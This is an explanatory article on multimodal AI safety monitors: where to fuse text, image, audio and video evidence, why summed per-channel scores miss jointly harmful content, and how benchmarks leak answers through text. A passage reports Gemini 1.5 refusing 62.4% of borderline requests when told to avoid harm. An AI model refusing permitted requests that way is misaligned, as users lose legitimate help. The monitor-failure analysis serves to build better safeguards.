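# Where multimodal AI monitors should combine evidence from text, images, audio and video

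## What is a multimodal monitor, and at which points can it combine its evidence?

A multimodal monitor is a classifier that decides whether content mixing text, images, audio and video breaks a safety policy. Some monitors check what users send to an AI model and what it produces, while others check what people post on a platform. Engineers also call them guardrails or safety classifiers. Much of a monitor's appeal is that it is a separate program from the model it checks. *OmniGuard* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a large model to fix each safety fault is expensive and can weaken its reasoning, whereas an outside check is more flexible.

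Each kind of input that a monitor reads is a channel, which research papers usually call a "modality". Fusion means combining evidence from several channels into one judgement. The designer of a monitor must decide where in the processing this happens. The monitor can combine nearly raw inputs, features or text produced from each channel, or separate verdicts on each channel. Radar and sonar engineers faced the same question decades before anyone built a safety classifier for video, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

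### Inputs, outputs and errors

A monitor for an AI assistant checks prompts, which may combine a typed question with a photograph, and responses, which may be harmful only as answers to a particular prompt. On a platform, it checks posts, such as a video clip with its soundtrack and caption. Live speech is harder because the monitor may have to judge a sentence before the speaker has finished it. The same is true of speech generated in real time by models such as Qwen2.5-Omni, on which Zhu and colleagues built their monitor.

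A monitor may return as little as one word. Zhu and colleagues write their monitor as a function, f(x | G) = (y, c, e), where x is the input, in any mixture of channels, and G is the set of policy guidelines. The function returns a label y, which is "safe" or "unsafe"; a list c of the policy categories that the input violates, which is empty if the input is safe; and a written explanation e. Many monitors also return a score, say between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the threshold above which an item counts as harmful.

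The monitor's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict, although Zhu and colleagues present it as showing the decision process. They trained the monitor on explanations from larger models that had already been given the correct label and only had to justify it. A monitor trained this way learns to write a plausible justification for a verdict.

A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful items it passes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and raises false alarms. Because harmful items are usually rare, even a small false-alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers. Suppose a platform handles a million posts a day, of which a thousand are harmful, and its monitor has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Each day, the monitor passes 100 harmful posts and flags the other 900, along with 9,990 harmless ones,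 so more than 90% of its flags are wrong.

Accuracy, the share of all items judged correctly, does not show this. The monitor in the example is 99.0% accurate, but a monitor that flagged nothing would be 99.9% accurate. On a test set that contains only unsafe samples, by contrast, accuracy is one minus the miss rate, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%. Zhu and colleagues report accuracy alone for benchmarks of this kind.

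### The three fusion levels

Sensor engineers usually distinguish three levels of fusion. Roheda, Krim and colleagues (2019), in *Event Driven Sensor Fusion*, define them by how much has happened to each sensor's data before they meet the rest:

- In data-level fusion, the system combines raw readings and only then draws an inference.
- In feature-level fusion, it first extracts information from each sensor's readings, then merges what it has extracted and draws an inference from the result.
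- In decision-level fusion, each sensor reaches its own decision, and a last step combines the decisions.

A monitor can combine its evidence through early fusion, feature-level fusion or late fusion. Early fusion joins raw or lightly processed inputs, so the channels share most of the processing. Feature-level fusion processes each channel with a separate encoder (a network that turns an input into a list of numbers) and then joins the resulting internal representations. Late fusion produces a separate score or verdict for each channel and combines only those.

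Mirza (2006), in *An Architectural Selection Framework for Data Fusion in Sensor Platforms*, rates data-level fusion high on both accuracy and required bandwidth. Decision-level fusion needs less bandwidth but rates low on accuracy. According to Mirza, data-level fusion also requires commensurate sources, meaning sources that measure in similar units. *An Improved Entropy-Weighted Topsis Method for Decision-Level Fusion Evaluation System* likewise restricts data-level fusion to data of the same type, and adds that the volume of data makes it slow.

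The comparison with physical sensors first fails at data-level fusion. An engineer can average the pixels of two aligned infrared cameras, but can't average a pixel with a letter or a sample of sound pressure. A monitor that reads text, pictures and sound therefore can't use data-level fusion in the strict sense. It must convert the channels into comparable numbers before combining them.

Land-mine detection is a closer parallel than the infrared cameras. *Feature-level and decision-level fusion of noncoincidently sampled sensors for land mine detection* (2001) deals with sensors that measure different quantities at different points. Its feature-level method fits a model to the sensor data and uses the model's parameters as features. The encoders in a modern monitor similarly turn data into features, but they learn to do so through training instead of using a hand-built model. The paper calls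 decision-level fusion the most convenient choice for such mismatched data but "suboptimal in principle", because a target that some sensors fail to detect does not get the full benefit of fusion.

### What the JDL levels grade

Defence engineers also use a better-known set of levels, which grade the kind of inference a system makes and have little to do with where its sources meet. They come from a model of data fusion that the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US government committee that oversaw defence research, produced in the late 1980s. *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II* (Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, 2004) lists signals and features at level 0, single objects such as vehicles at level 1, relationships among entities at level 2, impacts such as the consequences of a threat at level 3, and management of the fusion process itself at level 4. White, in *Data Fusion Group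 Perspective*, presents much the same progression as a ladder from the existence of an entity to threat analysis.

A system can make an inference at any of these levels from raw inputs or from finished verdicts. "This person is in danger" is a level 3 conclusion whether one network infers it from the whole clip or a rule derives it from three detector scores. Llinas and colleagues note that levels 0 to 3 can all apply to one entity at once, and that a system need not work through them in order. Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (ISIF Perspectives On Information Fusion, 2023) concede that the word "levels" can mislead, and add that machine-learning methods may infer situations directly from measurements. A neural monitor that takes in a video and outputs "threat" is an example.

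### Dasarathy's inputs and outputs

Belur Dasarathy, the founding editor of the journal *Information Fusion*, classified fusion processes by their inputs and outputs. In Electronic Design's *Sensor Fusion Brings System Inputs Together* (2010), Dasarathy explains that the inputs can be at one level and the outputs at another, so a label that covers only one of them is ambiguous. *A Review of Data Fusion Techniques* (Castanedo, 2013) describes the five resulting types, and the table adds a counterpart from content monitoring for each.

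| In | Out | Counterpart in a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Data | Two recordings of one voice merge into a cleaner recording |
| Data | Features | A network takes in frames and sound together and puts out one list of numbers |
| Features | Features | Separate video and audio features merge into a joint description |
| Features | Decision | A classifier takes in the features of all channels and puts out a verdict |
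| Decisions | Decision | A rule combines the verdicts of separate detectors |

Mirza's example of data in and features out is human sight, which derives depth from two flat images. Dasarathy's list has no row for raw data in and a decision out, which describes a network trained end to end when it is treated as a single step. The list does cover the steps inside such a network, where successive layers turn features into further features and the last layer produces a decision.

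Dasarathy also warns in the interview against overselling fusion. Each sensor costs something, so engineers should measure what each one contributes and leave out any whose contribution is very small or negative. A monitor's designer can run the same test by removing one channel at a time and measuring how both error rates change.

### Four designs and one clip

Suppose a student posts a ten-second video of a classmate waiting at a bus stop, with the caption "see you tomorrow". A voice-over gives the classmate's name and the time of the bus in a low, menacing tone. None of the words is threatening in itself, but most viewers would take the clip as a threat because the picture shows a victim and a place, the caption gives a day, and the voice conveys an intention. A monitor's design determines how much of this evidence it has when it judges the clip.

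**Text conversion** turns all the evidence into words. A speech recogniser transcribes the voice-over, a captioning model describes the frames, and the program joins both to the caption. A text classifier or a language model then judges the combined text, which might read: "Caption: see you tomorrow. Speech: [name], ten to eight. Video: a teenager waits at a bus stop." It can relate the three channels to each other, as in feature-level fusion, but with words as the features. The conversion loses the tone of voice unless the speech recogniser notes it, and without the tone, the text could describe two friends arranging to travel to school.

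Some tests would never expose that loss. Zhu and colleagues made one of their audio benchmarks by running existing written test items through a speech synthesiser. The harm in those recordings was already in the written words, so an accurate transcript would preserve it. A monitor based on transcripts could do well on that benchmark and still fail to flag the bus-stop clip.

**Separate detectors with combined scores** keep the tone but score it in isolation. This is late fusion, which takes in several decisions and produces one. Suppose a text classifier gives the caption 0.02, a video classifier gives the frames 0.05 and an audio classifier gives the voice 0.40, and the operator's threshold is 0.7. The highest score is 0.40 and the average is 0.16. Treating the scores as independent chances of harm gives 1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.60), or about 0.44. The clip passes under all three rules. The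 operator could lower the threshold to 0.4, but the monitor would then flag ghost stories and film trailers with sinister narrators. A trailer might even produce the same three scores as the clip, and no rule based only on the scores could distinguish them.

A third design has **separate encoders feeding a shared network**. The encoders convert the caption, the frames and the soundtrack into lists of numbers t, v and a, respectively. The program joins the lists end to end, and another network, trained on labelled examples, turns the result into a score. The monitor therefore computes h(t, v, a), while the separate detectors in the previous design allow only g(s₁, s₂, s₃), a function of three single numbers. The shared network can learn to give a hostile voice more weight when the picture shows an identifiable person and the text contains a promise to meet.

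The shared network can use only the information that the encoders keep. If the video encoder was trained to label scenes, its list may record "street, daytime, one person" and little about who the person is. If each encoder sums up the whole clip in one list, the shared network cannot determine whether the voice said the name while the classmate was in view. Each encoder compresses its channel without access to the others, so it may discard a detail that matters only in combination with another channel.

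The fourth design is a **joint model**, today usually an omni-modal language model, which takes in text, images, audio and video together. It too begins with encoders, but they pass on far more. The audio encoder produces a list of numbers for each short stretch of sound, and the vision encoder produces many lists for each sampled frame. The model then maps all of these into what Zhu and colleagues call a shared latent space, a common numerical format in which it also represents words, so that the caption, the frames and the voice become one long sequence. Each layer of the model can relate an item in that sequence to items from other channels through a mechanism called attention, and the last layer produces the label, the categories and the explanation. Both OmniGuard and the monitor in *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) judge all four channels within one model.

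With the bus-stop clip, this design can combine the tone, the name, the face on screen at that moment and the promise of tomorrow. Whether the model draws the right conclusion depends on its training. The only mixed examples that Zhu and colleagues list in their training data are text-image pairs, so their monitor would have to generalise beyond those examples to catch a threat spread across caption, video and voice.

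Real systems also mix these designs. Castanedo calls this multiple-level fusion, in which, for example, a raw measurement and a feature together produce a decision. A monitor might give a language model the video frames themselves along with a transcript of the speech. A staged monitor, which runs checks that need little compute first and passes selected cases to a judge that needs more, can use a different design at each stage.

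### Why "early" and "late" cause confusion

Papers use "early" and "late" differently because they judge a design from different points in the processing. An omni-modal language model has separate encoders, so by the sensor engineers' definitions it performs feature-level fusion. But machine-learning papers usually call it early fusion, because the channels are combined before the large language model processes them and most of the processing is shared. Some papers call the third design "late" because its encoders finish before their outputs are combined, while others use "late" only for combining scores.

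Two papers can therefore both report that early fusion beats late fusion even though they tested different things. One may have compared a joint language model with joined encoder outputs, while the other compared joined encoder outputs with an average of scores. A safer description states what form each channel is in when it is first combined with the others (a long sequence, a single list of numbers, a passage of text or a score) and how much computation follows.

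## When does the harm lie only in the combination of channels?

The benefit of combining a monitor's channels early depends on where the evidence of harm lies. When a caption contains a bomb threat, a text classifier can catch it without the video. The bus-stop clip is harder to catch because the threat appears only when a viewer considers the channels together.

### Redundancy, uniqueness and synergy

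Partial information decomposition, a method from information theory, gives these cases exact definitions. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, apply it to two channels and a label, for example a text, an image and the verdict "harmful" or "harmless". They split the total information that the two channels provide about the label into parts:

- Redundancy is information that both channels carry, as when a speaker threatens someone and the caption repeats the threat.
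- Uniqueness is information that only one channel carries, as when a slur appears in the caption of an ordinary landscape photo. Each channel has its own amount.
- Synergy is information that neither channel carries alone, as when a caption is friendly beside one picture and menacing beside another.

The unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. To measure synergy, Liang and colleagues compare the real data with imaginary datasets. In each of these, every channel keeps its own relationship to the label, but texts and images may pair up differently. They then find the imaginary dataset in which the two channels together reveal least about the label. Synergy is the real total minus that minimum:

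S = I_p(X₁, X₂; Y) − min I_q(X₁, X₂; Y)

Here X₁ and X₂ are the channels, Y is the label, I is the information the channels provide about the label, p is the real distribution, and q ranges over the imaginary ones. An older three-way measure equals redundancy minus synergy, so a dataset with large amounts of both could score zero.

The amounts depend on the definition. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (2023) notes that extending information theory to three or more variables remains an open challenge. This affects even two channels, because the label is a third variable.

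### A case that no sum of scores can solve

Suppose people send a monitor one of two texts with one of two photos, c and d. Both photos show a deadly mushroom next to an edible one, and d is the mirror image of c.

| | Photo c: deadly one on the left | Photo d: deadly one on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Text a: "Eat the one on the left" | Harmful | Harmless |
| Text b: "Eat the one on the right" | Harmless | Harmful |

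Each of the two texts and two photos appears in one harmful pair and one harmless pair. If all four pairs are equally common, neither the text nor the photo alone gives any information about the label, but together they determine it. This pattern is called "exclusive or", and Liang and colleagues calculate that it has one bit of synergy and no redundancy or uniqueness.

Now suppose that one detector gives each text a harm score, T(a) or T(b), another gives each photo a score, V(c) or V(d), and the monitor flags a pair when the sum reaches a threshold θ. To catch both harmful pairs, the monitor needs

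T(a) + V(c) ≥ θ and T(b) + V(d) ≥ θ.

To pass both harmless pairs, it needs

T(a) + V(d) < θ and T(b) + V(c) < θ.

Adding the first two conditions gives T(a) + T(b) + V(c) + V(d) ≥ 2θ, while adding the last two gives T(a) + T(b) + V(c) + V(d) < 2θ. These contradict each other, so no choice of scores and threshold satisfies all four conditions. Weighting the channels doesn't help, since a weight only rescales the scores.

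Any rule in which raising a channel's score can never turn a flag into a pass also fails. Such rules include the maximum, the average and "flag if either detector fires". If text a scores at least as high as text b, then a rule that flags the harmful pair (b, d) must also flag the harmless pair (a, d). If text b scores higher, a rule that flags the harmful pair (a, c) must also flag the harmless pair (b, c).

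Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, examined which rules a sum of per-channel scores can reproduce. With one yes-or-no feature per channel, there are 16 ways to label the four possible pairs, and sums can reproduce all but two, "exclusive or" and its reverse. With three features per channel, Hessel and Lee sampled more than five million random logical rules and found none that a sum could reproduce perfectly. Safety policies are not random rules, but the experiment suggests that sums can reproduce a smaller share of rules as the content gets richer.

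However, the proof applies only to scores that measure how harmful each channel looks. If the text detector instead outputs "left" or "right", and the photo detector outputs the side on which the deadly mushroom lies, a final step can flag the pair when the two match. This is still late fusion, because each detector finishes before the outputs are combined. The outputs could even be single numbers, with 0 for left and 1 for right, as long as the rule checks whether they are equal. But the designer must know beforehand which facts each detector should output.

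### Two harmless ingredients

Published examples of joint harm usually have a milder structure. Zhu and colleagues pair the text "I want to fly" with a photo of a person standing on a rooftop. Each is harmless on its own, but together they suggest a suicide risk. They also pair a video of police on patrol with the question "How to overcome obstacles". They interpret this combination as a sign of criminal intent, although the question has many innocent readings.

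Adding the detectors' scores can handle the rooftop example in isolation. If the text detector gives 0.4 to a wish to fly, the image detector gives 0.4 to a rooftop, both give 0 to everything else, and the threshold is 0.7, only the combination crosses it. This is a logical "and", for which Liang and colleagues' figures give 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy when the four combinations are equally common. The redundancy arises because either channel can rule out the harm. Addition solves this case despite the synergy, so synergy doesn't prove that combining scores must fail.

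The problem returns when the monitor has to catch a second combination. Suppose it must also flag the text "She drives home at six" when it appears with a photo of a cut brake hose. That text and photo now need raised scores too. But "I want to fly" with the brake hose is merely odd, and "She drives home at six" with the rooftop is an ordinary message. The monitor has to flag the two harmful pairs and pass the two crossed pairs, as in the mushroom case. A real policy covers thousands of such combinations.

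### Context that clears an item

Reading channels together also prevents false alarms. Mercari's *When One Model Isn’t Enough*, an engineering post from the Japanese online marketplace, describes a DVD with explicit artwork on its cover. An image classifier flags the cover, but the listing is legitimate because the title and description identify a sealed, commercially released film in a standard product category. Text can also make an ordinary image a problem, as when a seller adds sexually suggestive language to a normal product shot of lingerie on a mannequin.

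A rule that flags a listing if either detector fires can never clear the DVD, because the text classifier cannot cancel the flag on the image. A rule that adds the two detectors' scores can clear it if words such as "sealed DVD" lower the total, but the same words would lower the total just as much for a listing whose photo shows something else entirely.

Mercari's engineers therefore built a classifier that relates image features to text features, and they report that it improved on ambiguous cases. But in production they run it alongside an outside company's classifier and flag a listing if either one flags it. On 405 hand-labelled products, this lowered the miss rate from 13.8% to 12.1%. Those percentages are consistent with catching 100 and 102 of 116 adult listings, a gain of about two. A DVD that the in-house model clears can still be sent to human review, which the company accepts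 to keep adult content from reaching buyers.

### Matched variants in the Hateful Memes dataset

Testers can check whether a classifier reads the channels jointly by changing one channel and seeing whether the verdict changes as it should. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset built on this principle at Facebook. Its illustration, which isn't in the dataset, is the sentence "love the way you smell today" over a photo of a skunk. Replacing the skunk with roses makes the meme harmless, and so does changing the sentence to "skunks have a very particular smell".

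The team started with more than a million images from public social media groups and kept 162,000 after removing duplicates and images that weren't memes. Annotators cut these to about 46,000 candidates, rebuilt memes with licensed stock photos, and rated the results for hatefulness. For each hateful meme, they looked for a minimal replacement image and a minimal replacement text that would make it harmless. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) shows one such replacement for a caption containing the word "blast". The word suggests an explosion when the image shows a man in traditional dress, which makes the meme a racist stereotype, but it means a good time when the image shows friends dancing at a concert.

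The finished dataset has 10,000 memes. In the validation and test sets, 40% of the memes are hateful only when image and text are combined, and 10% are hateful in one channel alone. Another 40% are harmless variants, half with a new image and half with new text, and the remaining 10% are unrelated harmless memes. Because half the memes are hateful, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Classifier | Test accuracy |
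|---|---|
| Image only, best of two | 52.7% |
| Text only | 62.8% |
| Late fusion (average of image and text scores) | 63.2% |
| Image and text features joined, then a small network | 61.5% |
| Best joint model (VisualBERT, pretrained on captioned photos) | 69.5% |
| Trained human annotators | 84.7% |

Averaging the scores added almost nothing to reading the text alone. Kiela and colleagues conclude that more advanced fusion gives better results, but the systems they compared also used different image features. The late-fusion system summarised the whole image, while VisualBERT received separate features for regions picked out by an object detector. MMBT, another joint model, scored 62.8% with whole-image features and 67.7% with region features. With whole-image features, it did no better than averaging scores, so better image features probably account for much of the gain.

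The matched variants also give only limited evidence that a classifier must do more than add separate text and image scores. Text-only and image-only classifiers must each fail on some of them, because the same sentence appears with both labels and so does the same image. But a hateful meme and its two harmless variants have the same structure as the rooftop example, so a sum of scores could separate any one such trio by giving points to the sentence and to the skunk. To rule that out, the testers would need a fourth item that pairs the replacement text with the replacement image and is hateful.

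According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), the organisers of the accompanying competition later also made the data harder by choosing 140 harmless variants that VisualBERT misclassified and adding them to a new validation set. Scores on that set therefore partly reflect how much a classifier resembles VisualBERT.

### Removing the interaction from a trained model

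Hessel and Lee developed a direct test of whether a trained model uses the relationship between channels. It's called empirical multimodally-additive function projection, or EMAP. The tester runs the model on every text in a test set paired with every image, including pairs that never occurred together. Each original pair then gets a new score:

new score = (average score of this text over all images) + (average score of this image over all texts) − (average score over all pairs)

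Hessel and Lee prove that no other sum of a text score and an image score comes closer to the model's original scores, in squared error, than these new scores do. If the new scores are as accurate as the original ones, the model's accuracy on that test set didn't depend on relating the text to the images.

In the mushroom case, suppose a perfect model gives 1 to harmful pairs and 0 to harmless ones. The average score is 0.5 for every text, for every photo and for the whole set, so every pair gets a new score of 0.5 and the scores no longer separate harmful pairs from harmless ones. In the rooftop case, the harmful pair gets 0.75 and no other pair gets more than 0.25, so a threshold between those two scores still classifies every pair correctly.

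When a task requires interaction between channels, accuracy falls under the test. A neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8% on artificial data built so that neither channel was informative alone. A model called LXMERT fell from 70.3% to 40.5% and from 60.3% to 41.0% on two sets of questions about images, which were balanced so that the question alone wouldn't give away the answer.

Hessel and Lee then turned to seven tasks drawn from ordinary social media posts, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet or the intention behind an Instagram post. On six of them, removing the interaction between channels had essentially no effect on performance. On one Twitter sentiment task, a simple additive model reached 76.1% accuracy and a more flexible model that could relate the channels reached 80.9%. The flexible model still scored 80.7% after EMAP removed the interaction, so nearly all of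 its advantage came from better processing within each channel rather than from relating the channels.

None of the seven tasks concerned safety, and the models date from 2020. Hessel and Lee also stress that EMAP describes one model on one dataset. A model may ignore interactions between channels because the task doesn't need them, because it had too few examples to learn them, or because it reads the individual channels too poorly to relate them. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, but EMAP at least shows a monitor's designer whether a joint model uses the interactions it was built to capture. The number of model runs grows with the square of the test set's size, so each 500-item sample that Hessel and Lee suggest for large datasets requires 250,000 runs.

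### Benchmarks whose text gives the answer away

Many image-text safety benchmarks require very little joint reading of the image and text, because the text already describes the image's risky content. For example, a request about an online gambling site accompanies a picture of gambling. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) identified this problem and called it visual safety information leakage. They ran a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3 Vision, on four benchmarks, once with the full image-text pair and once with the text alone.

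| Benchmark | Flagged as a pair | Flagged as a pair and from text alone | Flagged only with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.80% | 54.40% | 0.40% |
| JailbreakV (raw requests) | 65.36% | 65.00% | 0.36% |
| HarmBench (multimodal part) | 30.91% | 30.00% | 0.91% |
| VLSafe | 91.35% | 91.08% | 0.27% |

These counts could understate joint harm, since a classifier that relies mostly on text would miss jointly harmful items and leave them out of the table. A training experiment also supports the finding. Hu and colleagues used only text to train the assistant LLaVA-1.5-7B to refuse harmful requests. It then responded safely to 96.4% of SafeBench and 99.6% of VLSafe, about as often as versions trained on image-text pairs.

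VLSBench contains 2,241 image-text pairs in which the text looks harmless, such as a question about getting fast results "with this equipment" next to a picture of drugs and syringes. The text-trained assistant responded safely to only 14.0% of items, compared with 21.3% to 35.5% for versions trained on image-text pairs. These experiments tested assistants, not monitors, but they show how a text classifier could pass for a multimodal monitor on a benchmark where the text gives away the harmful content of the image.

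Stopping the leak doesn't guarantee synergy. If the text is harmless and the picture shows an illegal weapon, the harm may be unique to the image, and a separate image detector could catch it. Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026), in *VLSU*, classify VLSBench as safe text with unsafe images. Hu and colleagues counter that two image detectors flagged none of the pictures, but those detectors look for sexual or otherwise explicit content, and much of VLSBench concerns other risks.

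The same objection applies to a larger dataset. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents 10,115 matched pairs in which the text stays the same, the image changes and the safety label flips. A model acting as judge rated the items from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). On two common training datasets, adding the image moved the average rating by only about 0.2, while the two halves of the matched pairs differed by 1.75. The 0.2 shift could understate the images' effect, because increases in some ratings can cancel out decreases in others. A classifier must use the image to distinguish the two halves of a matched pair, but it doesn't have to relate the image to the text, since a score for the image alone could separate them.

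Most of the apparent progress on VLSBench since 2024 may come from a change in scoring. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 95.3% of the items and the older Qwen2-VL-7B to 80.1%. Hu and colleagues had measured 13.8% for Qwen2-VL-7B. They used GPT-4o as the judge and counted a response as safe only if it refused or warned the user, whereas Wu and colleagues used a different judge and counted any response rated harmless as safe.

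### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

Other benchmarks select items whose parts are unsafe only in combination. SIUO has 167 of them, and *MSTS* (2025) contains 400 prompts across 40 kinds of hazard. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests such items separately from easier ones with unsafe text, an unsafe image or both, so that success on the easier items can't hide failure on the others.

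*MSTS* and *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also compare image-text prompts with written equivalents, and in both, models handled the written versions more safely. For *CSR-Bench*, the language model Gemini merged each image and question into a single sentence, so it had already connected the two. The gap therefore combines failures to read the image with failures to connect it to the question.

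Palaskar and colleagues at Apple come closest to measuring how often harm depends on the combination. They collected 8,187 image-text pairs and had the image, the text and the pair labelled separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" covers content that touches on a harmful subject without harmful intent, such as a history question. Of the 2,689 unsafe pairs, 2,401 (89%) had text that was unsafe on its own.

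Their figures for agreement between annotators allow a finer estimate. Of roughly 9,300 comparisons between two annotators on unsafe pairs, about 6% involved pairs where neither part was unsafe alone, and only 126, or 1.4%, involved pairs where both parts were safe. Three people graded most items, so the 126 comparisons represent about 40 pairs. The researchers chose the mix of items, so these shares don't show how common joint harm is in real traffic. Still, such pairs were rare even though the dataset was designed to cover them.

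On three-way classification, models correctly labelled about 90% of pairs when the image, text and combination were all unsafe, but only 20% to 55% when the image and text were safe separately but unsafe together. Each of the lower figures is based on about 40 pairs and could easily be off by 15 percentage points, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. People had less trouble, as two annotators agreed on 82.5% of these comparisons. In 34% of the errors on combined inputs, the model had classified both the image and the text correctly when given them separately. Palaskar and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, so current ones may do better.

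The reverse pattern, in which safe text makes an unsafe image acceptable to discuss, was about 20 times as common in their data, with 2,584 comparisons. For example, someone might show an assistant a photograph of a historical atrocity and ask when it happened. The models tended to misjudge safe and borderline combinations when either part was unsafe. This is the same mistake as flagging the sealed DVD for its cover.

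Instructions alone didn't fix this. When Palaskar and colleagues told Gemini 1.5 to avoid harm, it refused 90.8% of unsafe requests but also 62.4% of borderline ones. When they told it to be helpful, it refused only 10.4% of borderline requests but also only 53.9% of unsafe ones. Changing the instruction worked much like changing a threshold, since it reduced false alarms but increased misses.

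## What is lost when each channel is reduced to a verdict or a transcript first?

A harm score for one channel leaves out whatever matters only beside another channel, as the mushroom photos showed. Information theory sets a limit on every such summary, whether it is a score, a verdict, a caption or a transcript. Let X be the raw content of a channel, Y the label, and T anything that a program computes from X alone. According to the data-processing inequality,

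I(T; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I again stands for information about the label. The two sides are equal only if T keeps everything in X that bears on the label. If a policy bans a list of spoken words and nothing else, an error-free transcript keeps everything relevant. If the policy also covers menacing speech, the transcript may lose part of the evidence.

The inequality also holds for several channels at once, so an ideal early combiner is never worse than an ideal late one. The early combiner could always reach the same verdict by computing the summaries itself and applying the late combiner's rule to them.

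An ideal combiner would use the true probability of harm for every possible input. A real one has to estimate these probabilities from examples, which is much harder with raw inputs than with verdicts. Three yes-or-no verdicts have only eight combinations, and an engineer can count how often each one is harmful. A ten-second clip contains millions of pixel values, and any training set covers only a tiny fraction of the clips people could post. Labeled examples are also scarce. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) argues that a single audio judge needs recordings annotated for both their sounds and their policy violations, which are expensive to collect at scale.

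Training can also damage a joint model's perception. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a model that TikTok developed to moderate videos and live streams. The last training stage taught the model to follow instructions and reason across channels. It raised the model's accuracy on MMAU, a set of questions about audio, from 52.5% to 72.4%, but also raised its error rate on FLEURS, a multilingual speech-recognition test, from 18.0% to 33.9%. The finished model therefore recovered fewer words from the raw audio than a separate transcriber based on the earlier version would have.

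### The best rule for yes-or-no verdicts

Radar and sonar engineers worked out what late fusion loses in the 1980s, when communication links often couldn't carry every sensor's raw data and each sensor sent a central processor its verdict instead. Tenney and Sandell analysed such systems in 1981. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997) explain in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* that when two sensors' errors are scored jointly, the best threshold for each depends on the other's decision rule, so an engineer must solve for both together. Even identical sensors sometimes do better with different thresholds. A text team and an image team that each tune their own detector may therefore end up with a poor combination.

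Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, took the detectors as given and derived the best way to combine their verdicts. Let PD be the share of harmful items on which a detector raises an alarm (one minus its miss rate), and PF its false-alarm rate. Write u for the full set of verdicts on an item. The monitor should flag the item when passing it has the higher expected cost:

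P(harmful | u) × cost of a miss > P(harmless | u) × cost of a false alarm.

Bayes' rule turns this into a condition on how much more often harmful items produce these verdicts than harmless ones do:

P(u | harmful) / P(u | harmless) > [P(harmless) / P(harmful)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

Suppose the detectors are independent given the label, meaning that once we know whether an item is harmful, one detector's verdict doesn't help predict another's. The left side is then a product with one factor per detector, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum. Each alarm adds ln(PD/PF), and each silence adds ln((1 − PD)/(1 − PF)), which is negative for any useful detector. The monitor flags the item if the sum exceeds the logarithm of the right side.

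Take a post on which the text detector is silent while the image and audio detectors raise alarms.

| Detector | PD | PF | Verdict | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.9 | 0.05 | Silent | ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25 |
| Image | 0.7 | 0.1 | Alarm | ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.95 |
| Audio | 0.6 | 0.2 | Alarm | ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 |

The sum is about 0.79 before rounding, so the verdicts multiply the odds of harm by 2.2. If 1% of posts are harmful and both errors are equally bad, the threshold is ln(99), or about 4.6, and the post passes because its chance of being harmful has risen only from 1% to about 2.2%. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is ln(99/100), or about −0.01, and the monitor flags the same post. A majority vote would flag it in both cases because it doesn't account for the detectors' quality, the rarity of harm or how bad each error is.

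If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the monitor flags a post only when all three detectors fire. The false-alarm rate is then 0.1%, but the miss rate is 62%. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor flags a post when the text detector fires or when both of the others do, which gives a false-alarm rate of 6.9% and a miss rate of 5.8%.

Many operators use a simpler rule and flag an item if any detector fires, as Mercari does with its two classifiers. Suppose four independent detectors each have a false-alarm rate of 1%. The chance that none of them fires on a harmless item is 0.99⁴, or 96.1%, so the combined false-alarm rate is 3.9%. Out of a million harmless posts, the monitor would flag about 39,000, compared with 10,000 for a single detector. Viswanathan and Varshney report that this rule is suboptimal for large numbers of sensors, as is requiring every sensor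 to agree.

The comparison with radar is imperfect because the theory assumes that every sensor looks for the same event, such as the presence of an aircraft. A harmful post may contain a violent picture and an innocent caption, and the caption is no evidence about the picture. In the worked example, the lack of a flag from the text detector subtracts 2.25 because that detector usually catches harmful posts. But suppose it flags 5% of posts whether or not they contain violent pictures. For that kind of harm, PD equals PF, so the lack of a flag contributes ln(1) = 0, and the sum rises from 0.79 to 3.04. A designer should therefore measure PD and PF for each policy category and apply the rule separately to each.

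### What scores preserve

Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, calculated how much is lost when sensors send only verdicts. In their example, four independent sensors each have a PD of 0.95 and a PF of 0.05. A sensor's readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 when there is no target and on 3.29 when there is one. It raises an alarm above 1.64. Thomopoulos and colleagues compared three kinds of message:

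| What each sensor sends | Combined false-alarm rate | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| Verdict and one bit of confidence | 0.13% | 0.02% |
| Raw reading | 0.1% | 0.02% |

The extra bit indicates whether the reading was close to the threshold, and it recovers nearly all of the loss. A reading of 1.7 is hardly any evidence of a target, so an ideal rule would add only about 0.2 for it. A reading of 3.3 is strong evidence, so the rule would add about 5.4. If the sensor sends only "alarm", the central processor has to add ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, in both cases.

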